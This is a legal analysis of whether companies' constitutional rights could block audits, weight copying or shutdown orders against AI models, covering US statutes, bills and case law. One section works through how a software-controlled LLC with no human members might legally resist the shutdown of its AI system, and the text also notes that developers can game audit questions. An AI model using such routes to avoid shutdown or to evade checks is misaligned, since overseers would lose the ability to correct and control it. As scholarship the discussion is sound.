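# Whether companies' constitutional rights could block inspection, audit or shutdown of AI systems

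## What regulators want to do to AI systems and which rights stand in the way

Companies in the United States have some constitutional rights. The Fourth Amendment protects them against unreasonable searches and seizures, the Fifth protects them against losing property without fair procedure or compensation, and the First protects their speech. The Fourteenth Amendment applies much the same limits to state governments. These rights limit the government's power to find out how a company's AI system behaves or to have it switched off. How much they limit it is largely unsettled, because courts developed the rules in cases about warehouses, junkyards, pesticides and newspapers and have had few chances to apply them to AI models.

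Most of the disputes concern model weights, the numbers, fixed by training, that make up an AI model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A hosted model runs on servers its developer controls. Users send it requests and receive answers, and the developer can cut off their access. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download. Officials can study it without asking permission, but no order to its developer can recall copies already downloaded. Disputes over access to weights and over effective shutdown orders are therefore mainly about hosted models.

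### What an audit can learn

How much intrusion a regulator can justify depends partly on how much it could learn from less intrusive access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) sort access into levels in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With black-box access, an auditor can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind each word the model picks. White-box access gives the auditor full access to the model's internals, including its weights, and lets the auditor fine-tune it (train it a little further). Separately, an auditor may have "outside-the-box" access to the code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

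An auditor who can only query a model (black-box access) can show that it does something dangerous with a single bad answer, but has much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because there are far too many possible inputs to try. Auditors have to guess which inputs matter, and Casper and colleagues point out that ordinary test sets tend to miss jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers). Black-box access also doesn't let an auditor examine the model apart from any filter that screens its inputs or outputs. A developer that knows the test questions can fix the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Fine-tuning the model helps auditors because it can bring out abilities that the model has but doesn't normally display. Google disputed the need for deeper access in 2021, when it argued in lobbying on the EU's draft AI Act that there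 would always be better methods than looking at source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

The paper also describes a level of access called "de facto white-box", in which the auditor can run any process on the model but cannot copy the weights. This is probably the paper's most useful idea for a lawyer. According to its comparison of techniques, de facto access permits all the same attacks, interpretability methods and fine-tuning as full white-box access. If that's right, a regulator that insists on holding the weights needs a reason other than better tests, such as distrust of the developer's servers or a wish to preserve evidence, and the developer's lawyers will ask for that reason.

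### Eight things a government might do

In rough order of intrusion, a government can oversee a hosted model by:

1. Querying a public model. An official opens an account and types in prompts, as any customer could.
2. Demanding documents, such as safety plans, internal test results, training records or incident reports.
3. Testing before release. Government or private evaluators get access to a model that the public cannot yet use.
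4. Copying the weights, so that officials can run the model on their own machines.
5. Inspecting a site, by sending officials into an office or data centre.
6. Monitoring continuously, with evaluators or logging software that stay in place.
7. Publishing findings, or making the developer publish them.
8. Ordering a halt to a model's development, release or operation.

This order is only approximate. Publication can do more lasting damage than a site visit, because a disclosed secret can't be made secret again, while a halt of a few hours may do very little. Testing before release also covers two different arrangements. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) compares proposals that two AI companies published in June 2026. OpenAI's would make a federal evaluation mandatory, but the evaluator could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed its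 deadline, so the test is close to a demand for information. Anthropic's would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed, so the test includes a possible halt.

A temporary halt and a leak of the model's weights would harm a developer in different ways. A hypothetical developer, with round figures invented for easy arithmetic, is worth $10 billion and has a single hosted model, which cost $1 billion to train and earns $20 million a day. A one-week halt would cost the developer $140 million, or 1.4% of its value, and after 50 days the lost earnings would equal the whole cost of training. If the weights leaked, the model would keep running and may keep earning money for a while, but a rival would have it without paying the $1 billion to train it.

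### Where US law stands in December 2026

So far, laws written for the most capable ("frontier") models cover only the milder of these acts. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). They apply to models whose training took more than 10^26 computational operations, and they require large developers to publish a safety framework, issue a report with each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes how the laws differ. California allows 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. Illinois also requires outside audits. Fines run up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for repeat violations in the other two states.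 The invented developer earns $1 million in 72 minutes, so these fines would cost it much less than a halt would. A year after passing its statute, SB 53, California is still deciding how to implement it, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects those choices to matter well beyond the state.

Federal review of new models is voluntary on paper. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed several departments to set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and to design a framework under which developers could choose to give the government access to the strongest models. The government would have access for up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property.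 Under section 3(c), nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement for new models. This limit covers only that section, and elsewhere the order leaves agencies' existing legal authority unchanged. In the same month, a federal order took two Anthropic models offline.

The September accord signed by SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic is also voluntary (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, with no deadline for completing the audits.

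Constitutional rights matter much more once companies can't refuse government oversight, and three proposals in Congress would make it mandatory. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws.

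Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. If they are right, practice has departed somewhat from section 3(c).

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. It sets no binding federal safety standards and leaves the checking to independent verification organisations, although the July version included a power to suspend a model's development or deployment, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. The bill grew out of a June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have given licensed private auditors unredacted company material while allowing developers reasonable security limits to protect their trade secrets. (A trade secret is information that is valuable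 because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect.) In July the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presented the bill as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in force, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

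The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any deployment, even internal, and it would let the government require limits on how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. Its sponsors also promise "strong government oversight and due process", civil penalties, and emergency authority over models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The emergency power would start almost at once, but most of the rest would take 18 months to start, and Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem.

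Congress has enacted none of the three bills. Any that have not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### The rights

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Officials carry out a search when they intrude on something that a person or company reasonably expects to keep private, or when they physically intrude on property to get information. They seize property when they meaningfully interfere with the owner's possession of it. Reading the hypothetical developer's internal files is a search, and taking away its servers is a seizure. The amendment allows both if they are reasonable. Officials usually meet that requirement by getting a warrant from a judge, but some searches and seizures are reasonable without one.

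Procedural due process requires the government to give notice and a hearing to anyone it deprives of liberty or property. It generally limits how the government acts rather than what it may ultimately do, so an agency that gives the hypothetical developer fair warning and a fair hearing can still order the halt.

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay compensation for a taking, which is the appropriation of private property or regulation so severe that it counts as appropriation. If the government takes property outright, it owes compensation however small the loss. A regulation that leaves the owner in possession can also be a taking if it wipes out all of the property's economic value, a rule that courts developed for land. Most claims involve neither appropriation nor total loss, and courts decide those with the test from Penn Central, a 1978 Supreme Court case, which balances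 the economic loss, investors' reasonable expectations and the character of the government's act.

The government compels speech when it makes someone say or publish something. The First Amendment restricts compelled speech as well as censorship, so a company can object to publishing a required report even if the report is entirely true, though the objection may not succeed.

A prior restraint is a government order or licence requirement that stops speech before it happens, rather than punishing it afterwards. Courts are more hostile to prior restraints than to almost any other limit on speech, so developers have a strong incentive to describe a requirement to get a licence before releasing a model as one. That argument can succeed only if releasing or running a model counts as speech.

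Courts also vary in how closely they examine the government's reasons. Under rational-basis review, a law needs only a rational link to a legitimate purpose, and challengers nearly always lose. Intermediate scrutiny requires an important purpose and a reasonably close fit between that purpose and the law. Strict scrutiny requires a compelling purpose and the least restrictive means of achieving it, and few laws pass. These levels matter mainly for speech, because courts judge searches by whether they are reasonable and apply separate tests to takings and procedure. Much of any First Amendment case over an AI rule would be an argument about which level applies. If a court decides that the rule merely regulates business conduct, it will apply rational-basis review and the government is very likely to win.

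### Who wins what, and when

A facial challenge claims that a law is invalid in general, while an as-applied challenge attacks only the government's use of it in one case. A company can sometimes bring a facial challenge before any inspection takes place, and a win can stop enforcement altogether, but the company must meet a much heavier burden. Outside free-speech law, it usually has to show that the law has no valid applications. In speech cases, it can be enough to show that the invalid applications are substantial compared with the valid ones. Suppose a statute let officials enter any frontier developer's data centre without a warrant. A facial ruling against the statute would end the inspection programme, while an as-applied ruling for one developer might mean only that officials needed a warrant for that visit, and inspections elsewhere would continue.

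A company's ability to block government action can depend more on the remedy available than on the right it invokes. Claims about searches, speech and procedure can all lead to an injunction, a court order to do something or, more often, to stop doing it. Takings claims normally lead to compensation instead. As long as the owner can sue for that compensation, courts will generally let the government go ahead and leave the amount to be decided later.

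A court might later rule that a 30-day halt of the hypothetical developer's model was a taking and award all the lost earnings. The Treasury would then pay $600 million, but the model would still have been off for those 30 days, which is what a regulator afraid of a catastrophe wanted. If a court instead issued an injunction after two days, the developer would lose only $40 million and the model would be running again. A government that believes a model is dangerous should therefore fear an injunction far more than having to pay compensation, though the prospect of paying might well be enough to deter an agency with a small budget and a less certain case.

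| Government act | Rights it touches | A question it raises |
|---|---|---|
| Querying a public model | Search | Is it a search to do what any customer can do? |
| Demanding documents | Search; compelled speech; taking (of trade secrets) | Can the developer contest the demand before it faces a penalty? |
| Testing before release | Search; procedural due process; prior restraint | Must the release wait for the result? |
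| Copying the weights | Search and seizure; taking | What has the developer lost if it keeps the original? |
| Inspecting a site | Search | Do the officials need a warrant? |
| Monitoring continuously | Search; taking | How long can a single authorisation last? |
| Publishing findings | Taking (of trade secrets); procedural due process; compelled speech | Does the agency publish, or must the developer? |
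| Ordering a halt | Procedural due process; taking; seizure; prior restraint | Does the hearing come before the halt or after it? |

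## Which entities hold constitutional rights: companies, foreign firms and AI systems

A developer can invoke these rights only if it has them, and the Constitution never mentions corporations. The Fourth Amendment protects "the people", and the due process clauses protect any "person", so the Supreme Court has had to decide for each right whether companies have it.

### Why companies have rights

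Most explanations of companies' constitutional rights start from the people behind the company. On the derivative account, a company's rights derive from those of its shareholders, members or employees, who would lose protection if the government could reach them through the company. On the instrumental account, a company has rights because they benefit outsiders. For example, it may speak because the public benefits from hearing it. On the real-entity account, a company exists apart from its people and has rights of its own. Blair and Pollman (2015) reviewed two centuries of cases in *The Derivative Nature of Corporate Constitutional Rights* and concluded that the Supreme Court has never granted rights on the real-entity account, though scholars such as Tretyakov, in *Corporate Identity and Group Dignity*, have developed it.

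The choice of account matters a great deal for a company with no people in it, but hardly at all for a large AI developer, which has many employees, investors and customers whose interests a court could point to.

Lawyers usually cite *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886) for corporate personhood, but the case contains almost no reasoning about it. The dispute arose because California let most taxpayers deduct mortgages from the taxable value of their property but denied the deduction to railroads. The railroads refused to pay and claimed equal protection under the Fourteenth Amendment. In the lower court, as Blair and Pollman recount, Justice Stephen Field reasoned that corporations are protected because the people who unite in them don't lose their own protection by doing so. The Supreme Court ruled for the railroad on a narrower tax point. Its view that the amendment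 covers corporations is recorded in a remark by the chief justice, which the court reporter printed above the opinion.

Twenty years later, in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), the Supreme Court did give reasons, some for corporate rights and some against. Hale, an officer of a company involved in an antitrust investigation, had refused to give a grand jury the company's papers. The Court denied corporations the privilege against self-incrimination because a corporation is "a creature of the State", and the State keeps the power to investigate how the company uses its charter. But the Court also said that a corporation is an association of individuals and keeps its protection against unreasonable searches, uncompensated takings and unfair procedure. Justice Harlan would have denied corporations all Fourth Amendment protection because, in his view, they are not part of "the people". Under that reading,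 AI companies would have no Fourth Amendment objection of their own to an inspection.

In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Court struck down a federal ban on corporations spending their general funds on advertisements for or against candidates. The plaintiff was a nonprofit, but the ruling covered every corporation. The majority held that the government can't restrict political speech just because the speaker is a corporation, and its reasoning relied mainly on the interests of listeners. It also called corporations "associations of citizens" without saying which citizens it meant. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Constitutional Standing of Corporations* (2013) points out that the Court never discussed what a corporation is. Justice Stevens, dissenting, doubted that anyone could tell who is speaking when a large company runs a political advertisement.

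The Supreme Court gave the clearest statement of the derivative account in *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby Stores, Inc.* (2014). Family-owned companies objected on religious grounds to paying for some contraceptives in their employees' health insurance. They won under a statute, the Religious Freedom Restoration Act, so the decision did not settle their constitutional rights. But Justice Alito's opinion explained corporate rights in general. He wrote that corporations "cannot do anything at all" apart from the people who own, run and work for them. He argued that protecting a company from searches protects the privacy of its employees and others connected with it, and that protecting its property protects everyone with a financial stake in it.

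Blair and Pollman would turn this reasoning into a test, in which a court identifies the people from whom a company derives the right and checks that they joined together for a purpose related to it. An AI developer would easily pass for property rights, since its investors put in money to make more. It would have more trouble with political or ideological speech, because its shareholders have no particular message in common. The test is only a proposal, and *Citizens United* makes it hard for a lower court to distinguish between companies this way in political speech cases.

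### The privilege companies lack

Companies can therefore invoke equal protection as well as their rights over searches, property and speech. They can't vote, and they are not "citizens" under the clause that entitles citizens of one state to the privileges of citizens in another. The Fifth Amendment says that nobody can be compelled to be a witness against himself in a criminal case. Under *Hale*, a company can't use that privilege to withhold its records, and this is the limit that matters most to an AI regulator.

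Lawyers call this the collective-entity rule, and in *Braswell v. United States* (1988) the Supreme Court applied it to a man who had sole authority over his companies. Randy Braswell had run his business in his own name for 15 years before he incorporated it. He owned all of one company, which owned all of a second, and the other directors, his wife and mother, had no authority over the business. When a grand jury demanded the companies' records from him, he argued that handing them over would incriminate him personally, because it would confirm that the records existed, that he had them and that they were genuine. The Court agreed that he could have made this argument if he had never incorporated, but it ruled against him by five votes to four because he held the records on the companies' behalf. It did bar prosecutors from telling a jury that he personally had produced the documents.

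The rule doesn't depend on a company's size or on whether it is a corporation. The Court applied it to a labour union in 1944 and to a three-person law partnership in 1974. In defending grand jury subpoenas, the Department of Justice (2019) noted that a trial court had since applied it to limited liability companies (LLCs), which are governed largely by a contract among their members.

Suppose the hypothetical $10 billion developer has internal test results showing that its model helped someone plan a cyberattack. It can't withhold them on the grounds that they would help convict it. An engineer who deleted some of the logs can still refuse to testify about what she did, but she can't refuse to hand over the company's remaining logs if she is the employee in charge of them. If she has left and taken copies with her, whether she must hand them over depends on where she lives, because federal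 appeals courts disagree about whether the collective entity doctrine binds former employees, according to *Former Corporate Employees and the Collective Entity Doctrine* (2025). The developer may still object under the Fourth Amendment that a demand is too broad.

Maclin (2021) criticizes the rule in *Long Overdue*. He argues that the Court has repeatedly said that corporations lack the Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination but has never directly held this, and that nothing in the amendment's text justifies denying the privilege to their employees. He is mainly concerned with the employees. Even if the Court agreed with him, an agency could probably get the same records by having the company choose a different employee to produce them.

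### Foreign developers

A foreign company that operates abroad has no rights under the US Constitution. The Supreme Court reached this result in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International, Inc.* (2020). Congress funded groups fighting HIV/AIDS only if they adopted a policy opposing prostitution and sex trafficking. The Court had ruled in 2013 that this condition violated the free speech rights of American groups, which then asked for the same protection for their foreign affiliates. The Court refused, by five votes to three. Justice Kavanaugh's majority opinion reasoned that foreign citizens outside US territory have no constitutional rights, and that separately incorporated organisations are separate legal units even if they work together.

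Justice Breyer, joined in dissent by two other Supreme Court justices, thought the majority had misdescribed the case. The affiliates shared the American groups' names, logos and message, so in his view the government was distorting what Americans said. The majority answered that the American groups had chosen to affiliate with foreign ones and could disclaim the required statement.

For AI developers, constitutional protection depends on which company owns which assets, and where. A Chinese developer with all its staff and servers in China could not invoke the Fourth Amendment if American agents copied its weights there. If it set up a subsidiary in California, the subsidiary would have rights in its own property and speech but could not use them to protect its parent. By the same logic, an American developer that transferred its weights to an Irish subsidiary operating only in Ireland would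 lose whatever protection depended on owning them.

The rights of a foreign developer that rents servers in Virginia are less clear. The majority accepted that foreign citizens inside the United States may have some constitutional rights, and in *Russian Volunteer Fleet v. United States* (1931) the Court allowed a Russian company to claim compensation for property that the government had taken in the United States. The developer would therefore have a reasonable argument that the Constitution protects model weights stored in Virginia, though probably not copies stored abroad. Its American users might also have a claim. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court protected Americans' right to receive political mail from abroad without asking whether the foreign senders had rights. Users could use that case to challenge a ban on a foreign model only if the model's outputs count as speech.

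### AI systems as rights-holders

An AI system has no constitutional rights of its own under current law. No American court has recognised one as a legal person, and the only foreign precedent is Saudi Arabia's 2017 announcement that it had granted citizenship to a robot, Sophia. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, calls that grant "purported". Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect the First Amendment to protect what people create with language models but not the models as separate speakers. In a dispute over a shutdown, the model is therefore part of the developer's property, and the developer, not the model, can sue.

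Litigation over animals suggests that courts won't recognize AI systems as legal persons on their own initiative. American courts have consistently refused to treat animals as legal persons, citing dictionaries, what the drafters of constitutions and statutes intended, and the idea that only humans and the legal entities they create qualify. They have repeatedly told advocates to take the question to legislatures.

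Some state legislatures have already ruled out personhood for AI. Idaho's 2022 statute provides that artificial intelligence "shall not be granted personhood", and Utah's 2024 statute forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise it. Utah's definition covers the rights of "a person other than an individual" (Utah Legislature, *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)*), so the state can't give an AI system even the kind of personhood that companies have. Counts of these laws differ. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) includes North Dakota, but Liebman explains that the state's legislature removed the ban before passing the bill and left only a general definition of "person". *Can AI Be Conscious in Ohio* lists Tennessee's bill as passed, while the Regulatory Review listed it as pending in June 2026. Oklahoma's House passed a similar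 bill in March by 94 votes to 2. Ohio's bill would go further than a ban on personhood by declaring AI systems "nonsentient entities" for all purposes of state law (*Ohio House Bill 469*).

These statutes limit what state officials can do, but a state legislature can't decide who is a "person" under the federal Constitution. The statutes therefore have almost no direct effect on a federal shutdown order.

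Scholars who favor AI personhood argue that a system's interests may deserve legal protection if it can suffer, or if there is a real chance that it can. They add that personhood might help the victims of an AI system's mistakes, who could sue the system itself when nobody could have foreseen what it would do. Opponents reply that developers could use this to escape paying for the harm their products cause. They also worry that a company that could create a billion new rights-holders by copying a file might swamp elections or public debate. According to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, the sponsors of Idaho's and Utah's laws appear to have opposed AI personhood because they believed that personhood for anything other than *Homo sapiens* dilutes human rights.

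Several critics of the bans don't favour AI personhood now. *Can AI Be Conscious in Ohio* argues only that lawmakers can't settle a scientific question about consciousness by statute and should avoid lasting decisions on personhood. This seems right, partly because a legislature could grant some parts of personhood without others. It could, for example, let an AI system own property and pay damages without giving it any right to keep running. Liebman notes, however, that legal duties would probably bring some rights with them, including property rights and possibly due process. A law meant to make AI systems pay for the harm they do could therefore give them grounds to demand a hearing before officials switch them off.

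### A company with no human members

An AI system might get some of the benefits of personhood without any such law, by controlling a company. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, described one way in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). Someone forms an LLC and becomes its only member. The operating agreement, the contract that governs the LLC, commits it to act on the output of a particular piece of software. The founder then resigns. If the LLC survives, the software in effect controls a legal person that can own property, make contracts and sue.

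In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), Matthew Scherer rejected Bayern's reading of the LLC statutes. Lynn LoPucki, in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), accepted that such companies were possible but considered them dangerous, partly because ordinary punishments would not deter them. Liebman cites Linda Halsey, who wants Idaho to repeal its ban because it conflicts with the corporate personhood of companies operated through AI.

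An argument that a company of this kind could resist the shutdown of its AI system needs all of the following premises:

1. The company survives its founder's departure. Under the uniform act on which many states base their LLC laws, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can override. But an operating agreement is by definition an agreement of the members, and a court may well doubt that it can keep a company alive when there are none. A legislature could also close the gap with one sentence.

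2. It has constitutional rights although there are no people behind it. This contradicts the derivative account, and Justice Alito's remark that corporations can do nothing apart from their people would be the government's best quotation. The company has a reply, because the Court has protected organisations without owners before. In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), it upheld a college's charter against the state although the donors no longer had any direct interest in the property, on the ground that the corporation stood in their place. The college still had human trustees, however, and an AI-run company might have nobody except a founder who has left.

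3. It owns the system that the government wants to switch off. If the company rents access to a hosted model, the weights belong to the developer, and an order to the developer would stop the system without touching the company's property. The premise is more plausible if the company runs an open-weight model on its own servers.

4. It can get into court. Companies can appear in federal court only through a lawyer, and a judge may ask which human being hired this one and has authority to instruct them. The founder could try to prepare for this by writing a standing authorisation into the operating agreement, but whether it would hold is untested.

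5. Its rights would prevent the shutdown. Even an ordinary company with thousands of shareholders can't assume this, since it may win only a hearing or compensation. The AI-run company would have no stronger rights than the ordinary one, and like any other company it would have to produce its records even if they incriminated it.

The last premise is the weakest, since it fails for most companies, whoever runs them. The founder could avoid the objections to the first two by staying on as the sole member, taking no part in the business and letting the AI system make every decision. The LLC would then have the member that the statute requires, and a court looking for a human being behind the company would find one. Blair and Pollman's test would require the court to ask what that person had joined the company to do, but existing law doesn't clearly require this.

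## What counts as a search or seizure of an AI model

The Fourth Amendment protects a company only against searches and seizures. It does not require officials to have a warrant or a good reason for anything else they do to a model.

### The tests

Physical intrusion is the older of the two tests for a search. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the Supreme Court held that federal agents conducted a search when they attached a GPS tracker to a car and followed it for four weeks. The majority left cases that involve only electronic signals, with no trespass, to the newer test, reasonable expectation of privacy. Officials normally reach a hosted model over a network, so most disputes about models will depend on that test.

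That test comes from *Katz v. United States* (1967), in which agents had recorded a man's calls with a microphone on the outside of a phone booth. It requires that the person actually expect privacy and that society accept the expectation as reasonable. The Supreme Court reaffirmed the test in June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police had made Google go through its users' location records to find phones near a credit union around the time of a robbery, and six justices agreed that this was a search. The government argued that two hours of records revealed too little to count. The majority replied that neither how much officials learn nor what they find matters. A required evaluation of a private model can therefore be a search even if it turns up nothing alarming.

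Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but would drop *Katz* and ask whether officials looked through someone's "papers" or "effects". He reads "effects" as covering almost any personal property, and one history he cites includes commercial goods. Model weights would easily qualify as effects on that reading, but no other justice joined his opinion.

Under *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), the government seizes property when it meaningfully interferes with someone's possession of it. An order to switch a model off is harder to classify than the removal of a developer's servers. The developer keeps the weights and can still study or copy them, so a court would probably treat the order as a limit on use rather than a seizure, unless officials also locked the developer out of its machines.

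Both search tests apply to business property, with less protection for whatever outsiders can observe. In *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man who had refused to let a fire inspector into his locked warehouse without a warrant. In *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), the Environmental Protection Agency had a 2,000-acre chemical plant photographed from a plane after Dow refused an inspection on the ground. The Court ruled five to four that this was not a search, although Dow guarded the plant closely and trade secret law might have stopped a competitor from taking the same pictures. It gave the open parts of the plant less protection than the inside of the buildings, and it suggested that surveillance with equipment unavailable to the public might need a warrant.

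The inside of an AI developer's private server is much more like the warehouse in *See* than the outdoor pipework in *Dow*. Officials could probably photograph a data centre's cooling equipment from the air to estimate how much computing goes on inside, and this would not be a search, but entering and reading the files would be.

### Querying a public model

An official who queries a public model as any customer could is not searching it. In *Maryland v. Macon* (1985), a plain-clothes detective browsed in an adult bookshop and bought two magazines. The Supreme Court held that he had not searched the shop, because it displayed the magazines to every customer, and had not seized them, because the clerk had sold them to him. The same reasoning applies to an official who pays for an account and types in prompts, and even more clearly to one who downloads an open-weight model.

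The comparison weakens as the official acts less like an ordinary customer. Developers often give a model hidden instructions, and a jailbreak may get the model to reveal them. A developer could liken this to a shopper opening a drawer behind the counter. An agency might also send millions of automated queries to build an imitation of the model, which the developer's terms of service may forbid. Courts haven't decided whether either would be a search. Breaking the terms of service probably wouldn't by itself make the conduct a search, since Dow lost even though a competitor might have been liable for doing the same thing.

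### Testing an unreleased model

The public can't use an unreleased model, and its developer normally limits which of its own staff can access it. If a law forces the developer to give officials white-box access, those officials are looking through private files, which is clearly a search.

Required black-box testing, in which the evaluator sees only the model's answers to the evaluator's questions, is probably a search too, but the point is undecided. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court held that making railway workers give breath, blood and urine for testing was a search, even though a breath test reveals little more than alcohol level. A developer could argue that officials do something similar when they make a private model produce answers for analysis. The analogy is imperfect because much of the Court's reasoning concerned the privacy of the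 human body.

The government's best answer is probably *Wyman v. James* (1971). A mother had to let a caseworker visit her home to keep receiving welfare payments. The Court said the visit was not a search, partly because she could refuse and would lose only the payments. An agency could likewise argue that a developer can refuse the test and not release its model. This argument is less convincing if the developer has already spent $1 billion on training, and less convincing still under the SAFE AI Act draft, which requires testing before internal use. The voluntary access in Executive Order 14409 avoids the problem as long as the developer really is free to refuse.

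### Copying the weights

Officials who enter a developer's private server to copy a model's weights have carried out a search, whatever they do with the copy. If the copying is also a seizure, the developer has grounds to demand the copy back. Otherwise, the government may be able to store it indefinitely.

Courts have disagreed for decades about whether copying information is a seizure. *Redefining Possessory Interests* (Taticchi, 2010) observes that many have held it is not, because the owner still has the information. *Fourth Amendment Seizures of Computer Data* (Kerr, 2010) traces this view to *Arizona v. Hicks* (1987), in which an officer wrote down the serial numbers of stereo equipment he suspected was stolen. The Supreme Court held that recording the numbers did not interfere with anyone's possession of them or of the equipment. A trial court later applied similar reasoning to a file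 that FBI agents had downloaded from a remote server, because the original remained intact and its owner could still use it. By that reasoning, the hypothetical developer has lost nothing, because its model is still running and earning $20 million a day.

In 2008, on the other hand, a federal court in Virginia held that agents had seized the information in a congressman's papers by photographing them, because he no longer had sole possession of it. This reasoning fits AI weights better, since much of their value to the developer comes from nobody else having them.

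Kerr once thought that copying data was not a seizure, but he now argues that it is one if no human has observed the data first and the copying interrupts the data's normal course of possession or transmission. He reasons that a copy preserves evidence for the government's later use, as taking a physical object does. In *Hicks*, by contrast, the officer had already seen the serial numbers, so writing them down only helped his memory. Kerr's test would very likely treat copying a model's weights to a government server as a seizure, because nobody reads billions of weights before copying them and such a copy is well outside the developer's normal use.

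Recent decisions also favour the developer. In *People v. Seymour* (2023), the Colorado Supreme Court held that copying a Google user's search history was a seizure because it infringed the user's right to exclude others. Kerr argued against this view in *Can Copying Data Be a Fourth Amendment Seizure* (The Volokh Conspiracy), saying that copying should count as a seizure only where looking at the data would be a search. Otherwise, he said, police would need a warrant for almost any record, because handing over a record usually involves copying it. His rule would defeat a claim about open weights, but not one about weights on a private server.

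In December 2025, a federal court in Washington, DC, applied the right to exclude to files that the government had held for years. According to the opinion in *Richman v. United States*, as published by FindLaw, the government had kept a complete copy of a law professor's computer after closing an investigation. The court held that keeping the copy was a continuing seizure. The seizure was reasonable at first but became unreasonable once agents searched related files without a new warrant, because the search showed that the government was not protecting the files. The court ordered the government to return the files but let it leave one sealed copy with another court. A developer could cite this ruling against an agency that kept model weights on poorly secured machines. However, the professor complained about the government's own searches, and a court might treat the risk of theft by outsiders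 differently.

The government still has a good argument in Washington, where the federal appeals court requires an interference with possession that the common law would have treated as a property tort (a wrong for which the owner could sue). The *Richman* court quoted this requirement but didn't name the tort. The government could argue that early common law protected the paper a secret was written on much more clearly than the secret itself. An agency could avoid the dispute by running its tests on the developer's machines, the de facto white-box access that Casper and colleagues describe, although this would still be a search.

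### Records held by a cloud provider

Many developers rent computing power from a cloud provider, which holds records about them. Under the third-party doctrine, people who voluntarily give information to someone else have no reasonable expectation of privacy in it. The Supreme Court applied this to a customer's bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to dialled telephone numbers in 1979. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it refused to apply the doctrine to a week of mobile phone location records, which are very revealing and hard to avoid creating. *Chatrie* extended that refusal to Google's location records, although users had to switch on the service that created them.

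A developer probably can't use the Fourth Amendment to stop its cloud provider from reporting how many chips it rented, for how long and at what price. These records resemble the bank records in *Miller*. The provider creates them to run its own business, and renting thousands of chips is a negotiated purchase rather than an unavoidable part of daily life. The developer has a stronger claim to protection for the weights and training data it stores on the provider's servers. The *Chatrie* majority said that people reasonably regard their emails and documents as their own even when Google stores them. It was discussing individuals and their phones, but a court would probably treat a company's stored files the same way.

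Courts have not decided how to treat detailed operating data, which falls between the two. A second-by-second record of how chips exchange data might reveal much about a model's design. In his dissent in *Chatrie*, Justice Alito argued that police had received only a spreadsheet of facts about Chatrie's movements, and that nobody owns such facts. A government could make the same argument about a summary that a provider compiled from its logs, but the majority treated the spreadsheet as the product of a search.

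*Compute Monitoring* (Lu 2025, *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*) considers laws that would make cloud providers look more closely at what their customers do. In 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring providers to report foreign customers who train large models with capabilities useful for malicious hacking. A provider can't judge a model's capabilities from an invoice, and often it can't see anything else. Customers can encrypt their files and keep the keys, and they can use confidential computing, in which the hardware shields data from the provider even during processing.

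Lu concludes that compelled inspection of customers' encrypted work may be an unconstitutional search, for two main reasons. First, she argues that a provider that must inspect customers' work for the government becomes a government agent, so the Fourth Amendment applies to the inspection. She contrasts this with cases about images of child sexual abuse, in which several appeals courts held that companies were not government agents when they chose to scan for the images, even though a statute required them to report what they found. By the same reasoning, she thinks the 2024 proposal would have been safe if it had covered only what providers already knew. Second, she argues that customers who encrypt their work have a reasonable expectation of privacy in it, much as they would in a locked container.

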